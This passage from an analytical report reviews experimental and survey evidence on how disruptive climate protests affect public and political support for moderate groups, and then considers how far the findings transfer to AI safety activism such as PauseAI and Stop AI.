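A large French experiment found no sign of such a gain for a more moderate climate group. In the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who read about the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These drops were larger for more extreme actions.

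A German experiment also found no gain for moderates, but no loss either. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, gave 1,698 people an invented news report about climate activists near the transport ministry in Berlin. The activists either demonstrated in a park or blocked the street next to it, and in one version of the blockade a driver tried to pull a protester away. Average support for the protest on an 11-point scale was 8.0 for the park demonstration and below 6 for both versions of the blockade. Support for the activists' demands and feelings about Fridays for Future, the more moderate youth climate movement, barely changed.

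### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. The next table compares extreme tactics with milder ones, except in the French experiment, where the comparison is with a control group.

| Experiment | Support for those using extreme tactics | Support for moderates | Support for the cause or its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Lower | Higher | No drop found |
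| Feinberg and colleagues | Lower | Not the question tested | Lower in five of six experiments |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Lower | No gain found | Lower |
| Joly and colleagues | Lower for the protest itself | No change found | No change found |

Radical tactics make the protest or the group behind it less popular in all of these experiments, but their effects on support for the cause are much less consistent. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests left people more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, than moderate protests did. Nylund, one of the researchers, was surprised that the extreme protests reduced support for the activists but not for climate action.

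Milder tactics could explain the missing gains in the German experiment, since a road blockade may be too tame to make other activists look good by comparison. That explanation fits the French experiment poorly, because the tactics there included damage to infrastructure, much like the property damage in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment.

Whether people already know the groups could matter more. Simpson and colleagues invented their groups, as did Dasch and colleagues, so participants knew almost nothing about them beyond a short text. Joly and colleagues asked about Fridays for Future, a real movement that many Germans had presumably already made up their minds about, a month after the radical climate group Last Generation had blocked 12 major roads in Berlin. Among people who read about the demonstration in the park, 23% wrongly recalled that the activists had blocked the street,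 an impression so strong that one more news report is unlikely to change it.

It may also help if moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, found that a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, but not when they endorsed them. The moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments did neither. The American groups in Dasch and colleagues' study had split over tactics, a kind of distance, but the gain there was smaller than in Britain, perhaps because an old disagreement matters less than public criticism.

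Simpson and colleagues always showed participants two groups, so their result shows that a moderate group does better beside radicals than beside other moderates, but not that it does better than it would alone. A second moderate group might have made Global Warming Warning seem redundant and lowered its score to 69.31, in which case the radicals simply didn't lower it. This matters for deciding whether a radical group should exist at all, because the alternative may be no second group rather than a moderate one.

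Peaceful marches can also change opinion. In the German experiments of *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*, people who read about ordinary demonstrations felt more sympathy for the climate movement than a control group did. Blockades and attacks on art reduced sympathy, mainly among left-leaning people, since right-leaning people had little sympathy to lose. An experiment that compares a blockade only with a march therefore overstates how much sympathy the blockade loses, because the difference includes the sympathy the march gains.

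Some studies were too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.14. An 80% chance of detecting one requires about 1,650 people, split evenly between two versions. The climate experiment had 1,656. The relevant half of Dasch and colleagues' American study had only about a one in four chance, and Kane's replication about one in eight. Even Joly and colleagues had about a one in two chance, so their result doesn't rule out a small gain for Fridays for Future.

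Sample size doesn't explain the French result. If the 8,001 participants were divided evenly among the four protests and the control group, the study had a more than 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. The result is therefore the most serious evidence against a general positive radical flank effect among the public, though it comes from a preprint that may not have been peer reviewed.

A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, as summarized in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radical groups can strengthen or weaken moderates and seldom leave them unaffected. But null results are harder to publish, so moderates may be unaffected more often than the published studies suggest. In these experiments, the most likely result for the moderate group seems to be a small gain or none.

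### The limits of reading one invented article

Participants in these experiments had to read about the protest. In real life people choose what to read, and dramatic protests attract more coverage. In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, a critique of *The activist's dilemma*, James Ozden objects that the experiments remove this advantage by showing every protest to the same number of people. A stunt that does less good per viewer than a march could do more good in total if far more people see it.

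This objection is strong when seeing the protest makes people at least slightly more supportive. Suppose a march raises support for the cause by two points among 1,000 people, and a stunt raises it by half a point among 100,000. The stunt gains far more supporters in total. But extreme actions lowered support for climate policy in France, and if the stunt also lowers support, say by half a point, a larger audience makes the damage worse. Publicity might still help by putting an issue on the political agenda. An experiment can't measure that effect if it makes everyone read about the issue.

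A more basic problem outside the laboratory is that the contrast effect requires people to know about both groups. Someone who sees activists glued to a road on the evening news may never hear of the research institute drafting a bill on the same subject. The radicals' publicity can't improve the institute's image with that person unless they come across its work, perhaps months later, when the protest is no longer fresh in their mind.

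News coverage is also rarely as neutral as the descriptions in an experiment. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) notes that real coverage of climate activism is often judgmental or openly biased. Opponents also have an incentive to tell the public that the moderates and radicals are one group. Simpson and colleagues expect that this could shrink the moderates' gain or turn it into a loss, but none of their participants heard from an opponent.

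Dasch and colleagues measured support by asking participants whether they would join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts, but participants didn't have to do any of these things. They also answered right after reading, so a gain of a few points might have vanished by the following week, or grown after months of similar headlines. Surveys around real protests come closer to testing whether such gains last or grow, because people have seen the actual coverage and already have opinions about the groups.

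The experiments also recruited ordinary members of the public. An official who meets a moderate group every month knows far more about it than a participant who has read one paragraph, and may react differently when radicals appear.

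## How did the public react to disruptive climate protests?

In November 2022, activists from the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent five days blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto its overhead gantries, often alone or in pairs. They wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it could question the same people about a real moderate group before and after a real radical campaign.

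### The M25 blockade

YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on November 4, three days before the protests began, and reached 1,415 of them again between November 14 and 21. The moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a large environmental organization. Ostarek and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of Just Stop Oil | 87% | 92% |
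| Supported Friends of the Earth | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| Average support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 |
| Average identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| Average support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 |

These changes are small. About 26 more people in every 1,000 supported Friends of the Earth after the blockade than before it. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) cite this study and write that surveys around real events support a positive radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

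Support for climate policies rose more than support for Friends of the Earth. According to the *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, the policies were an end to exploration for new fossil fuels, an end to new oil and gas licences, and a government programme of home insulation. But the researchers mostly attribute the rise in policy support to COP27, the United Nations climate summit held from November 6 to 18. This complicates their main finding, because the summit could also have increased support for Friends of the Earth. A control group that never heard about the blockade would have helped to separate the effects of the blockade and the summit, but the study had none, and one would have been hard to find in a country where 92% of people said they knew of Just Stop Oil.

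The researchers found that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness was associated with a rise of 0.14 points in identification with Friends of the Earth and 0.09 points in support for it. If there were no real link, associations at least this strong would turn up less than 1% of the time.

But awareness rose by only 0.21 points on average. Even if awareness of Just Stop Oil caused people to warm to Friends of the Earth, multiplying the two numbers gives a gain of about 0.03 points in identification and 0.02 in support, roughly a third of the gains in the table. Unless the blockade also influenced people who already knew the group well, whom this calculation would miss, most of the gain came from something else.

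People who followed the news closely that fortnight may also simply have learned more about both groups. The researchers reply that if general attention to climate news were responsible, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should have gone with greater support for climate policies. It did not, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. This is a reasonable reply, but coverage of the summit could still have made Friends of the Earth look good without changing anyone's mind about oil licences. The survey questions about the two groups also came one after the other, which may have contributed to the result by encouraging respondents to contrast them.

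The researchers also found signs of polarization. Among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil supported climate policies less. Among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more supported the policies more. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people with one another, but much weaker when they looked at how each person had changed over the fortnight, so it may mostly reflect opinions that people held before the protests.

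James Ozden, who co-wrote the study, described the result to Grist as "a good-cop, bad-cop approach". He founded Social Change Lab, which advises protest movements as well as studying them, but the researchers registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

Social Change Lab had also commissioned three YouGov surveys around Just Stop Oil's protests in spring 2022, when the group was blockading oil depots. Its post *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* reports no drop in support for climate policies. One reader objected that a few days might be too soon for a backlash to appear. The reply was that if one were coming, some sign should have appeared at the height of the disruption. That is plausible for anger about traffic, but less so for a bad reputation formed by years of newspaper coverage.

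### When drivers and courts hit back

Protesters who block roads sometimes get hurt, and some activists hope this will win them sympathy, as it did for peaceful civil rights marchers. Joly and colleagues tested the idea in their German experiment, in which one version of the news report had a driver trying to pull a protester off the road. They predicted in advance that the driver's aggression would win back some of the support the blockade had lost.

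Support for the protest was no higher when the driver intervened. It averaged 5.6 on the 11-point scale, compared with 5.9 when activists only blocked the street, a gap that could easily be chance. Green Party voters, who would be expected to side with the activists, rated their actions lower in the version with the driver. That was one result among several subgroups, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

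The reports also had no detectable effect on people's feelings about climate activists in general or about Last Generation, the group best known in Germany for such blockades. They also did not change how likely people were to vote for any of the major parties. This is one of the few experiments relevant to any officials who judge a protest partly by how it might affect their own party's vote.

Joly and colleagues recruited participants through social media and an email list, and two-thirds of them were men. The sample was also more left-wing than the German population. The main results were similar among right-leaning voters and regular drivers, which makes the skew less worrying. For ethical reasons, the researchers couldn't show people severe violence, so a more brutal attack might still produce sympathy.

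State punishment did not win the activists sympathy either. In *Radical Climate Movements*, Sprengholz and Meier (2024) gave 1,132 Germans a description of Last Generation's goals and tactics. Half then read that politicians had condemned the group and a court had jailed one of its members for eight months. The others read that some politicians showed understanding and that courts had ruled in the activists' favour. Each participant had a chance to win 100 euros and decided how much of it they would give to Last Generation if they won.

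Sprengholz and Meier expected harsh treatment of the activists to increase donations from the roughly 39% of participants who thought German climate policy was too weak. These participants gave slightly less after reading about it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants who thought climate policy already went too far also gave less. That drop was also small, but the statistical evidence for it was stronger. Donations were high among the few participants who considered the state's response both strict and inappropriate. On average, participants found strict treatment of the activists more appropriate than lenient treatment.

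So repression seems to help protesters only if the audience already thinks they don't deserve it. Television viewers in the 1960s saw police attack people marching for the vote. The Germans in these studies, most of whom had little sympathy to begin with, pictured people who had glued themselves to a road in front of commuters.

### The activists, the cause and the demand

Jarren Nylund, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues ran two studies on whether dislike of activists spreads to their cause. Anthropocene Magazine reports that the first involved 178 Australian psychology students and the second 511 people in the UK, chosen to match the country's political balance. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a protest in which activists blockaded a building and defaced it with spray paint. The target was either a fossil fuel company's headquarters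 or a shop or shopping centre open to the public.

In both studies, people who read about the blockade thought the activists less moral, felt less connection with them and supported them less. The extreme protest left people more concerned about climate change only in the second study, which also asked about the wider climate movement. The paper's title refers to a drop in "movement support", but Nylund told Anthropocene Magazine that the drop was in support for the activists who used the disruptive tactics.

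Nylund suggests that the climate cause may be unusually resilient because so many people already accept that it is urgent. If he is right, unpopular activists would damage a newer cause more easily. The studies were also fairly small. The British one had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, the size that Simpson and colleagues found for moderate groups, so it could have missed a small loss of support for the wider movement.

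Disruptive protests may draw attention to a cause while reducing support for the protesters' specific demand. *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) describes experiments by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt. Some participants read a news article about activists who had either blocked a Danish motorway or interrupted a televised snooker match in Britain, while others read no article. Those who had read one were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change among the most important political issues. But the Danish activists were protesting against new motorways, and people who read about their blockade were somewhat more likely to support building them.

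Vandeweerdt considers the gain in attention much larger than the backlash. A group that wants people to think about climate change at all might accept the backlash, but a group that has to win a particular vote on motorways probably shouldn't.

The other studies had similar results, and none found that disruption increased support for the activists' demands. Joly and colleagues found no change in support for the protesters' demands, and support for climate policies fell in the large French experiment. In the M25 study, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for its policies, though this could be due to chance.

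The effect of the choice of target is less clear. Nylund and colleagues found no difference between reactions to a protest at a fossil fuel company and one at a shop, though they had expected people to be more forgiving of the first. Nylund thinks participants may have seen the company's employees as ordinary people, much like shoppers. By contrast, the preprint *Disrupting the “wrong” target?* reports that participants judged protests more immoral and supported the activists less when the protests affected people or institutions that participants thought undeserving of disruption. The two results are compatible if reactions depend on whether the audience blames the target, since the audience may not agree with activists that a company is responsible for climate change.

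### Last Generation in the news and online

Most people learn about a blockade from the news. The University of Hamburg's blog Climate Matters summarizes research by Hendrik Meyer and colleagues, who are members of the blog's team. They compared German coverage of Last Generation with coverage of Fridays for Future, the more moderate youth movement. News outlets usually discussed Fridays for Future in connection with its demands, but all the media in the study covered Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and crime.

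That difference should help Fridays for Future, since a positive flank effect depends on the distinction journalists were drawing. But right-wing populist outlets tended to treat climate protests in general as criminal, and conservative and right-leaning outlets used angry language even about Fridays for Future. Readers of these outlets were therefore less likely to learn that the two groups differed.

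Meyer and colleagues also studied posts about both groups on X. Actions that disrupted daily life, such as activists gluing themselves to roads, drew much stronger reactions and more polarization. Insults and toxic language came mainly from right-wing users. The people posting insults presumably didn't support the activists beforehand, so the abuse is weak evidence that the movement lost supporters. It could still affect moderates if politicians or journalists mistake posts on X for public opinion.

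A Dutch student thesis, *Measuring the radical flank effect of radical environmental protest*, tested more directly whether radical protest helps moderate groups. After Extinction Rebellion blocked part of the A12 motorway in The Hague on January 28, 2023, Twitter mentions of four less radical organizations, including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund, rose significantly, but the share of positive messages stayed the same. The blockade seems to have drawn attention to these organizations without making people like them more.

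Hostile coverage might also cost a movement money. In the main experiment of *Do Words Matter?*, 1,907 people in Britain earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers, read a report about climate activists, and chose whether to give some of their earnings to a climate charity. People gave slightly less after a negative report than after a neutral one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points in donations, so any harm from a single hostile article is probably smaller than that, though three years of hostile articles could have a larger effect.

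### Just Stop Oil over three years

Berglund and colleagues followed Just Stop Oil from its launch in 2022 until March 2025, when it announced an end to its disruptive protests. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had belonged to other climate groups that practise civil disobedience.

Just Stop Oil was very good at getting into the newspapers. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a march in London at least a hundred times larger than Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil got more coverage that month. However, the coverage was mostly about disorder and crime. Over the three years, newspaper articles that mentioned the group were almost as likely to be about tennis as about climate change, because its activists had disrupted Wimbledon. The *Daily Mail* used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles on the group.

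Journalists also wrote less about what the activists wanted. Most sampled articles from April 2022 quoted an activist, but by June 2023 the share had roughly halved. Even the sympathetic *Guardian* clearly stated Just Stop Oil's demand in only 2 of 34 articles in June 2023, down from 19 of 27 in April 2022. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say with reasonable accuracy what it was asking for.

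Public concern about climate change in Britain barely changed over this period. In a 2023 survey, 82% of people, and 74% of those who had voted Conservative in 2019, agreed that climate change was an important issue, while only 16% of people had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. If a very unpopular group could destroy support for its cause within three years, the fall should have been visible in these polls. But the polls can't rule out that concern would have risen without Just Stop Oil.

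Opinion on Just Stop Oil's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences, did change for a while. In May 2023 more people supported the ban than opposed it. By July opponents outnumbered supporters, and by February 2025 supporters were ahead again. Conservative voters accounted for most of the swing. Berglund and colleagues attribute the swing to the Conservative government, which was defending new licences as a way to depend less on Russian energy. They doubt that Just Stop Oil changed people's minds, because hardly anyone knew what it wanted.

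Disruptive protests could hurt Labour even among voters who didn't know what Just Stop Oil was demanding. Grant Shapps, then the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". This attack relied on guilt by association, so voters only had to dislike the group and hear that Labour was on its side. Even so, the damage seems to have been limited. Labour later took office and kept its ban on new oil and gas licences, and public support for the ban recovered.

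The clearest long-term setback was legal. The Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher laws against protest, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of its activists to four to five years in prison. When a 2023 survey asked about nonviolent disruptive protest without naming any group, 29% of respondents favoured prison. A 2024 poll that asked about Just Stop Oil's prisoners found that a majority welcomed their sentences. The polls asked different questions a year apart, but Berglund and colleagues take them as a sign that people are more willing to punish Just Stop Oil than disruptive protesters in general.

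Anti-protest laws can hurt moderate groups without changing anyone's opinion of them, because the laws also apply to groups that the public likes. According to police statistics that Berglund and colleagues cite, the police had mainly used the new powers against Just Stop Oil itself. The researchers concede that the group may have been somewhat counterproductive in this respect, though they think it unfair to blame people for their own repression. Even if such blame is unfair, the group's protests may have contributed to laws that moderate groups must also follow when they plan a march.

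### Insulate Britain and the credit for policy

Just Stop Oil said it was stopping because it had won its demand for no new oil and gas licences. Berglund and colleagues found that newspaper articles about these licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of the group. But the government was arguing about licences at the same time, and the researchers say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests.

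The same difficulty arises with Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks made it very unpopular. British newspapers mentioned insulation twice as often in the months after its protests began in September 2021 as they had before, according to Energy Monitor. Mentions in Parliament also rose. Insulation seldom makes the news, so the roadblocks probably caused at least part of the increase.

More mentions lead to a new policy only if ministers notice the coverage, decide they must respond, and then do something they would not have done anyway, or do it sooner. Rising energy prices were also pushing them towards insulation. *The impacts of climate activism*, from Commons Library, an online library for activists, relays researchers' estimate of a 10% chance that Insulate Britain sped up the government's policy package by about a year, which is an expected speed-up of roughly five weeks.

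Five weeks could still be very valuable, since a national insulation programme affects many homes and a small group of protesters costs little. But by the same estimate, there is a 90% chance that Insulate Britain did not bring the package forward in this way, and its activists would have faced arrest and public anger either way.

Commons Library reports that the Green Party's vote share rose by 2 to 2.5 percentage points in parts of Germany exposed to Fridays for Future demonstrations. These were mostly marches and school strikes, which are milder than blockades, so the result is weak evidence of how a blockade would affect votes.

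### Chamberlain and Madsen's review

For their 2025 review, Chamberlain and Madsen systematically searched for studies of radical flank effects. According to Climate Matters, many of the studies found that moderates benefited from the contrast with radicals, but the result depended heavily on what the radicals did. Radicals seemed more likely to hurt moderates when they used violence, and the backlash often spread beyond the group responsible.

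According to the review, moderates can benefit even from radicals the public dislikes, as long as people find the radicals' concerns understandable and don't think their actions cross a moral line, such as by hurting someone. This fits Just Stop Oil fairly well. Few people liked the group, but most shared its worry about the climate, and Friends of the Earth lost no support in the two weeks around the M25 blockade.

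The tactics people consider immoral vary by country. Meyer suspects that in Germany, where he calls the car a "sacred cow", blocking a road may offend people as much as violence does elsewhere, and he thinks Last Generation's actions had rather negative results. Joly and colleagues' participants didn't think less of Fridays for Future because of the blockade, but the public might judge a moderate group it has barely heard of more harshly.

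## Do these findings apply to AI safety groups and policymakers?

Most of the public has barely heard of any AI safety group, but funders feared the reaction of officials, experts and AI company staff, many of whom already know the insider groups. Social Change Lab acknowledged that its M25 surveys covered only public opinion, which is one part of the worry that radical tactics can taint a field. The closest research on the other parts is about elected politicians, and much of it builds on a theory about what protesters show to people in power.

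### Tilly's four signals

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that people in power respond to protesters who display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthy protesters behave like respectable citizens. United ones want the same thing, and committed ones keep going even when it requires sacrifice. From these signals, politicians can learn who is in a possible bloc of voters, what they want, how many there are and how much they care.

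*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested the theory on 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and six party leaders. Researchers visited the politicians in their offices and showed each one two invented television reports about a march for a fairer asylum procedure. The reports varied in four ways. The march drew either more than 5,000 people or about 500, which was fewer than expected. The marchers all had the same demand, or some had come to call for peace in Syria. The day ended calmly, or with smashed shop windows and arrests. The protesters either had marched ten days earlier and planned to march again, or had no further plans.

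After each report, the politicians answered questions on scales from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points higher their answers were when a signal was strong than when it was weak.

| Signal | Importance of the issue | Agreement with the protesters | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Unity | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Numbers | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

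Unity and numbers had clear effects on all three measures, while worthiness had a clear effect only on agreement. The figures for commitment could be due to chance, though politicians were more willing to mention a committed protest to their colleagues. Even the clear effects were small, at roughly 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations, about the size of the gain Simpson and colleagues found for moderate groups among the public.

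Smashing windows somewhat reduced agreement with the marchers, but it did not clearly make politicians less willing to speak out or ask a question in parliament. The estimate is imprecise enough that their willingness could have dropped by about a third of a point.

The politicians' existing beliefs mattered far more. The model predicted an intention to act of 9.54 for a French-speaking left-wing specialist in asylum who fully supported asylum-seekers, and 2.21 for the exact opposite profile. Strengthening all four signals together raised the average only from 4.2 to 5.3. Comparing two extreme profiles somewhat overstates the importance of prior beliefs. Even so, a minister who already takes AI risk seriously seems unlikely to stop because of one bad march.

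However, many politicians have firmer views on asylum than on advanced AI. Wouters and Walgrave expected protests on newer issues to have more influence, and that influence could help or hurt the protesters.

AI protests have been small by this standard. The London march of February 2026 drew a little over 300 people, fewer than the march shown to the Belgian politicians in the low-turnout version of the experiment. Organizers can attract a bigger crowd by inviting other groups, but those groups may bring other demands. In the experiment, a single clear message had about as much effect as a tenfold increase in crowd size. PauseAI shared the London march with Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies, so a reporter could easily have described the marchers as divided. The American walkout in October united nurses, consumer advocates and climate activists behind one call for a freeze,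 which is closer to what impressed the Belgian politicians.

A march that fails to impress politicians doesn't necessarily put them off. Everyone in the experiment saw a protest, so the results can't show whether a small march is worse than no march.

In three online experiments, *How Tilly's WUNC Works* found broad support for the idea that people's impressions of the same four signals influence whether they would take part in a movement. Organizers therefore may not have to choose between impressing politicians and attracting members.

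### Who gets a meeting?

AI safety groups worry about access to officials at least as much as about officials' opinions. In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) asked about access directly. The 1,003 politicians, mostly municipal councillors, imagined a protest about affordable housing in their own municipality. The protest had either 10 or 500 participants. Either the protesters chanted peacefully in the street, or some of them squatted in an abandoned house and disturbed the neighbours. They made either a general demand, to end the housing crisis, or a specific one, to convert a vacant office space into affordable housing.

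Politicians were more willing to listen to the peaceful protesters, offer them a meeting and raise the issue within their party. The larger crowd made politicians more likely to raise the issue within their party and more willing to send the police, but no more likely to listen or offer a meeting. The specific demand made no clear difference.

Leuschner's explanation is that politicians respond to protesters who might vote for them. On average, politicians guessed that 33% of the peaceful protesters were their own voters, compared with 25% when some were squatting. They made these guesses after saying how they would react, so some may have been justifying their answers. But left-wing politicians' answers fit the explanation, because they expected about as many of their voters among the squatters as among the peaceful protesters and were about as willing to listen to both.

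Politicians may find it harder to guess how AI protesters vote, because support for an AI pause is not tied to the left or right in the way that squatting is. They may then judge the protesters more by their behaviour, which would favour PauseAI over Stop AI.

Leuschner (2024) also ran an experiment with 1,124 local politicians in Sweden, about a protest over school budgets. *Asymmetric Responsiveness* reports that politicians were more responsive when they shared the protesters' policy preferences, particularly if the politicians were on the left. Right-wing politicians responded less to protests in general, including right-wing protests, apparently because they considered protest less legitimate. This is a reason to expect less from marches aimed at a right-wing government, but it isn't evidence that such a government would punish a think tank for them.

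All three experiments measured how politicians responded to the protesters, not to a moderate group working on the same issue, so none measured a radical flank effect. A councillor who refuses to meet squatters might also avoid a housing charity, or might be more willing to meet the charity because it seems more respectable. The politicians were also only predicting their own behaviour, and may have overstated their willingness to listen because they know voters like politicians who do.

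Votes are also a poor guide to how civil servants and company staff will react, since neither group stands for election, though a civil servant might still worry about embarrassing a minister. Employees of an AI company are in a different position because the protesters are often outside their office, accusing them of endangering the world. None of these experiments recruited civil servants or employees of a company that protesters had targeted.

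### Evidence from inside legislatures

Surveys of US congressional staff suggest that personal contact is very effective. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) draws on three surveys conducted between 2004 and 2015. In each, at least 94% of staff said that a visit from constituents would have "some" or "a lot" of influence on an undecided lawmaker. "Some" is an easy standard to meet, and the foundation's work includes helping citizens communicate with Congress. In *What protesters are doing right (and maybe wrong) in the Trump era*, the foundation's president, Fitch, recommended a direct and reasonable approach but did not rule out that sustained protest could influence lawmakers.

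These surveys provide clearer support for organizing than for protest. A group that recruits and trains people can send them to a lawmaker's office as well as to a march, while a think tank in the capital usually can't send constituents from the lawmaker's district.

Protest can change what politicians work on. Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations affected how much attention an issue received in parliament, government and new legislation. Attention doesn't imply approval, though, since a politician can raise an issue to attack the people protesting about it.

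That seems to have happened in Germany. *Protests as Discursive Anchor Points*, by Joly and Borbáth, analysed more than 36,000 speeches in the German parliament between 2021 and 2025. Its preliminary results show that right-wing parties, above all the populist Alternative for Germany (AfD), were much more likely than others to respond to Last Generation's protests. They mostly ignored the activists' demands and used the protests to discredit parties that favoured climate policy. Conservative parties were more likely to express support for farmers' protests against climate measures. Those protests were also disruptive, so the politicians were evidently not objecting only to disruption.

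This is guilt by association in a legislature, but the speakers already opposed climate policy. Their speeches don't show that anyone who had supported it changed their mind.

Some evidence also suggests that protest and insider work help each other. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a 2010 study by Johnson and colleagues, which found that American movements had most influence on environmental policy when protest and institutional advocacy worked side by side. The fund pays for disruptive climate activism, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Both kinds of work may also increase when a cause is already close to succeeding, which could produce the same pattern. Still, the finding counts against the idea that protest generally harms insider work.

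### How does AI differ from climate change?

A contrast effect requires an audience that can tell two groups apart. Friends of the Earth was well known in Britain long before the M25 blockade. Few members of the public could name an insider AI safety group, so most have nothing to compare with PauseAI. Social Change Lab similarly suggests that its result may apply best to large movements with radical and moderate factions that are easy to distinguish.

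Officials vary much more than the public in how well they know these groups. A civil servant who works on AI every day may have read a think tank's reports for years and is unlikely to confuse its staff with protesters, but a legislator who deals with AI twice a year might well do so. Flank effects, whether good or bad, are therefore probably larger among generalist officials than among the specialists whom insider groups meet most often.

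Expert disagreement makes AI safety more vulnerable to protest backlash than climate policy. Nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, so an official can despise Just Stop Oil without doubting climate change. AI researchers disagree about whether their field could cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn that AI could lead to human extinction, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has dismissed such fears. An official who can't settle that dispute may judge the case for AI safety partly by who is making it.

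Party politics currently gives AI safety some protection from protest backlash. The AfD could use Last Generation against its rivals because some of them were known for climate policy, whereas no major party is known for wanting to pause AI. In the United States, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal jointly proposed licensing for AI developers in 2023. But protest could weaken this protection by making the issue look partisan. The partners in the October walkout included groups that usually side with Democrats, which might lead a Republican official to see AI safety as a left-wing cause. Insider groups could then lose access even if the protest was lawful and popular.

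The AI safety movement is also much smaller than the climate movement. Extinction Rebellion's far larger marches gave Britons examples of climate activists other than Just Stop Oil. AI safety has no marches of that size, so one frightening incident could shape its reputation more easily. But officials are also less likely to notice a small movement's ordinary marches.

Finally, insider groups and activists in AI safety have closer ties than their tactics suggest. A few funders pay for much of the field, and some activists and policy researchers share social circles. Opponents can point to these ties to present the two as one group. In the Austrian experiment, the moderate group benefited from distancing itself from the radicals, but criticizing friends in public is awkward, and the criticism is less convincing when both sides have the same donor.

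That is a reasonable argument for a large funder of insider groups to stay away from radical activists, but a weaker argument against anyone else funding them.

### Lawful marches and blockades

Most of the research on backlash tested tactics that PauseAI forbids, such as blocking roads, damaging property and threatening people. In many of these studies, a lawful march was the mild alternative, so they are not evidence against PauseAI's marches.

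PauseAI is more radical in its demand than in its tactics. If AI resembles the causes that Simpson and colleagues tested, PauseAI could be unpopular with the public without harming insider groups. It is harder to predict how politicians would react, because Leuschner compared vague demands with specific ones rather than modest demands with extreme ones, and Wouters and Walgrave kept the main demand the same throughout.

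The research on disruption is more relevant to Stop AI, which has blocked OpenAI's doors. But blocking a company's entrance inconveniences far fewer people than closing a motorway, and the evidence on whether the target matters is mixed. Even road blockades may do little to public opinion in the short term. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, used the timing and location of Last Generation's protests to estimate their effect on Germans' environmental attitudes and support for the Green Party, and found no direct effect.

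A violent attack, such as the petrol bomb thrown at Altman's home, can make officials worry about their own safety. Experiments on marches or roadblocks cannot show how officials would then treat a think tank that gives similar warnings. A hostile reaction to the attack also would not show that officials object to lawful marches.

### How well does each finding transfer?

The ratings in the last column are judgements about how closely each study's audience, tactics and setting resemble those of AI safety.

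| Finding | Audience | Tactic | Transfer to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| United and larger protests persuaded politicians more (Wouters and Walgrave) | Belgian national and regional politicians | March, sometimes with smashed windows | Fairly good for how politicians see protesters; no evidence on insider groups |
| Peaceful protesters were more likely to get a hearing and a meeting (Leuschner) | Belgian local politicians | Chanting or squatting | Fairly good for comparing PauseAI with Stop AI; no evidence on insider groups |
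| Right-wing politicians responded less to protest (*Asymmetric Responsiveness*) | Swedish local politicians | Protest over school budgets | Moderate, since AI has no clear party side |
| Right-wing parties used protests to discredit rivals (Joly and Borbáth) | German members of parliament | Mainly road blockades | Weak now; stronger if AI becomes a party issue |
| A radical demand did not change support for moderates (Simpson and colleagues) | Americans recruited online | Marches and teach-ins | Good match for PauseAI's tactics; weak for officials |
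| Radical tactics slightly raised support for moderates (Simpson and colleagues) | Americans recruited online | Blockades, property damage, threats | Weak, since few people know both kinds of AI group |
| Support for Friends of the Earth rose slightly around a blockade (Social Change Lab) | British public | Motorway blockade | Weak, for the same reason |
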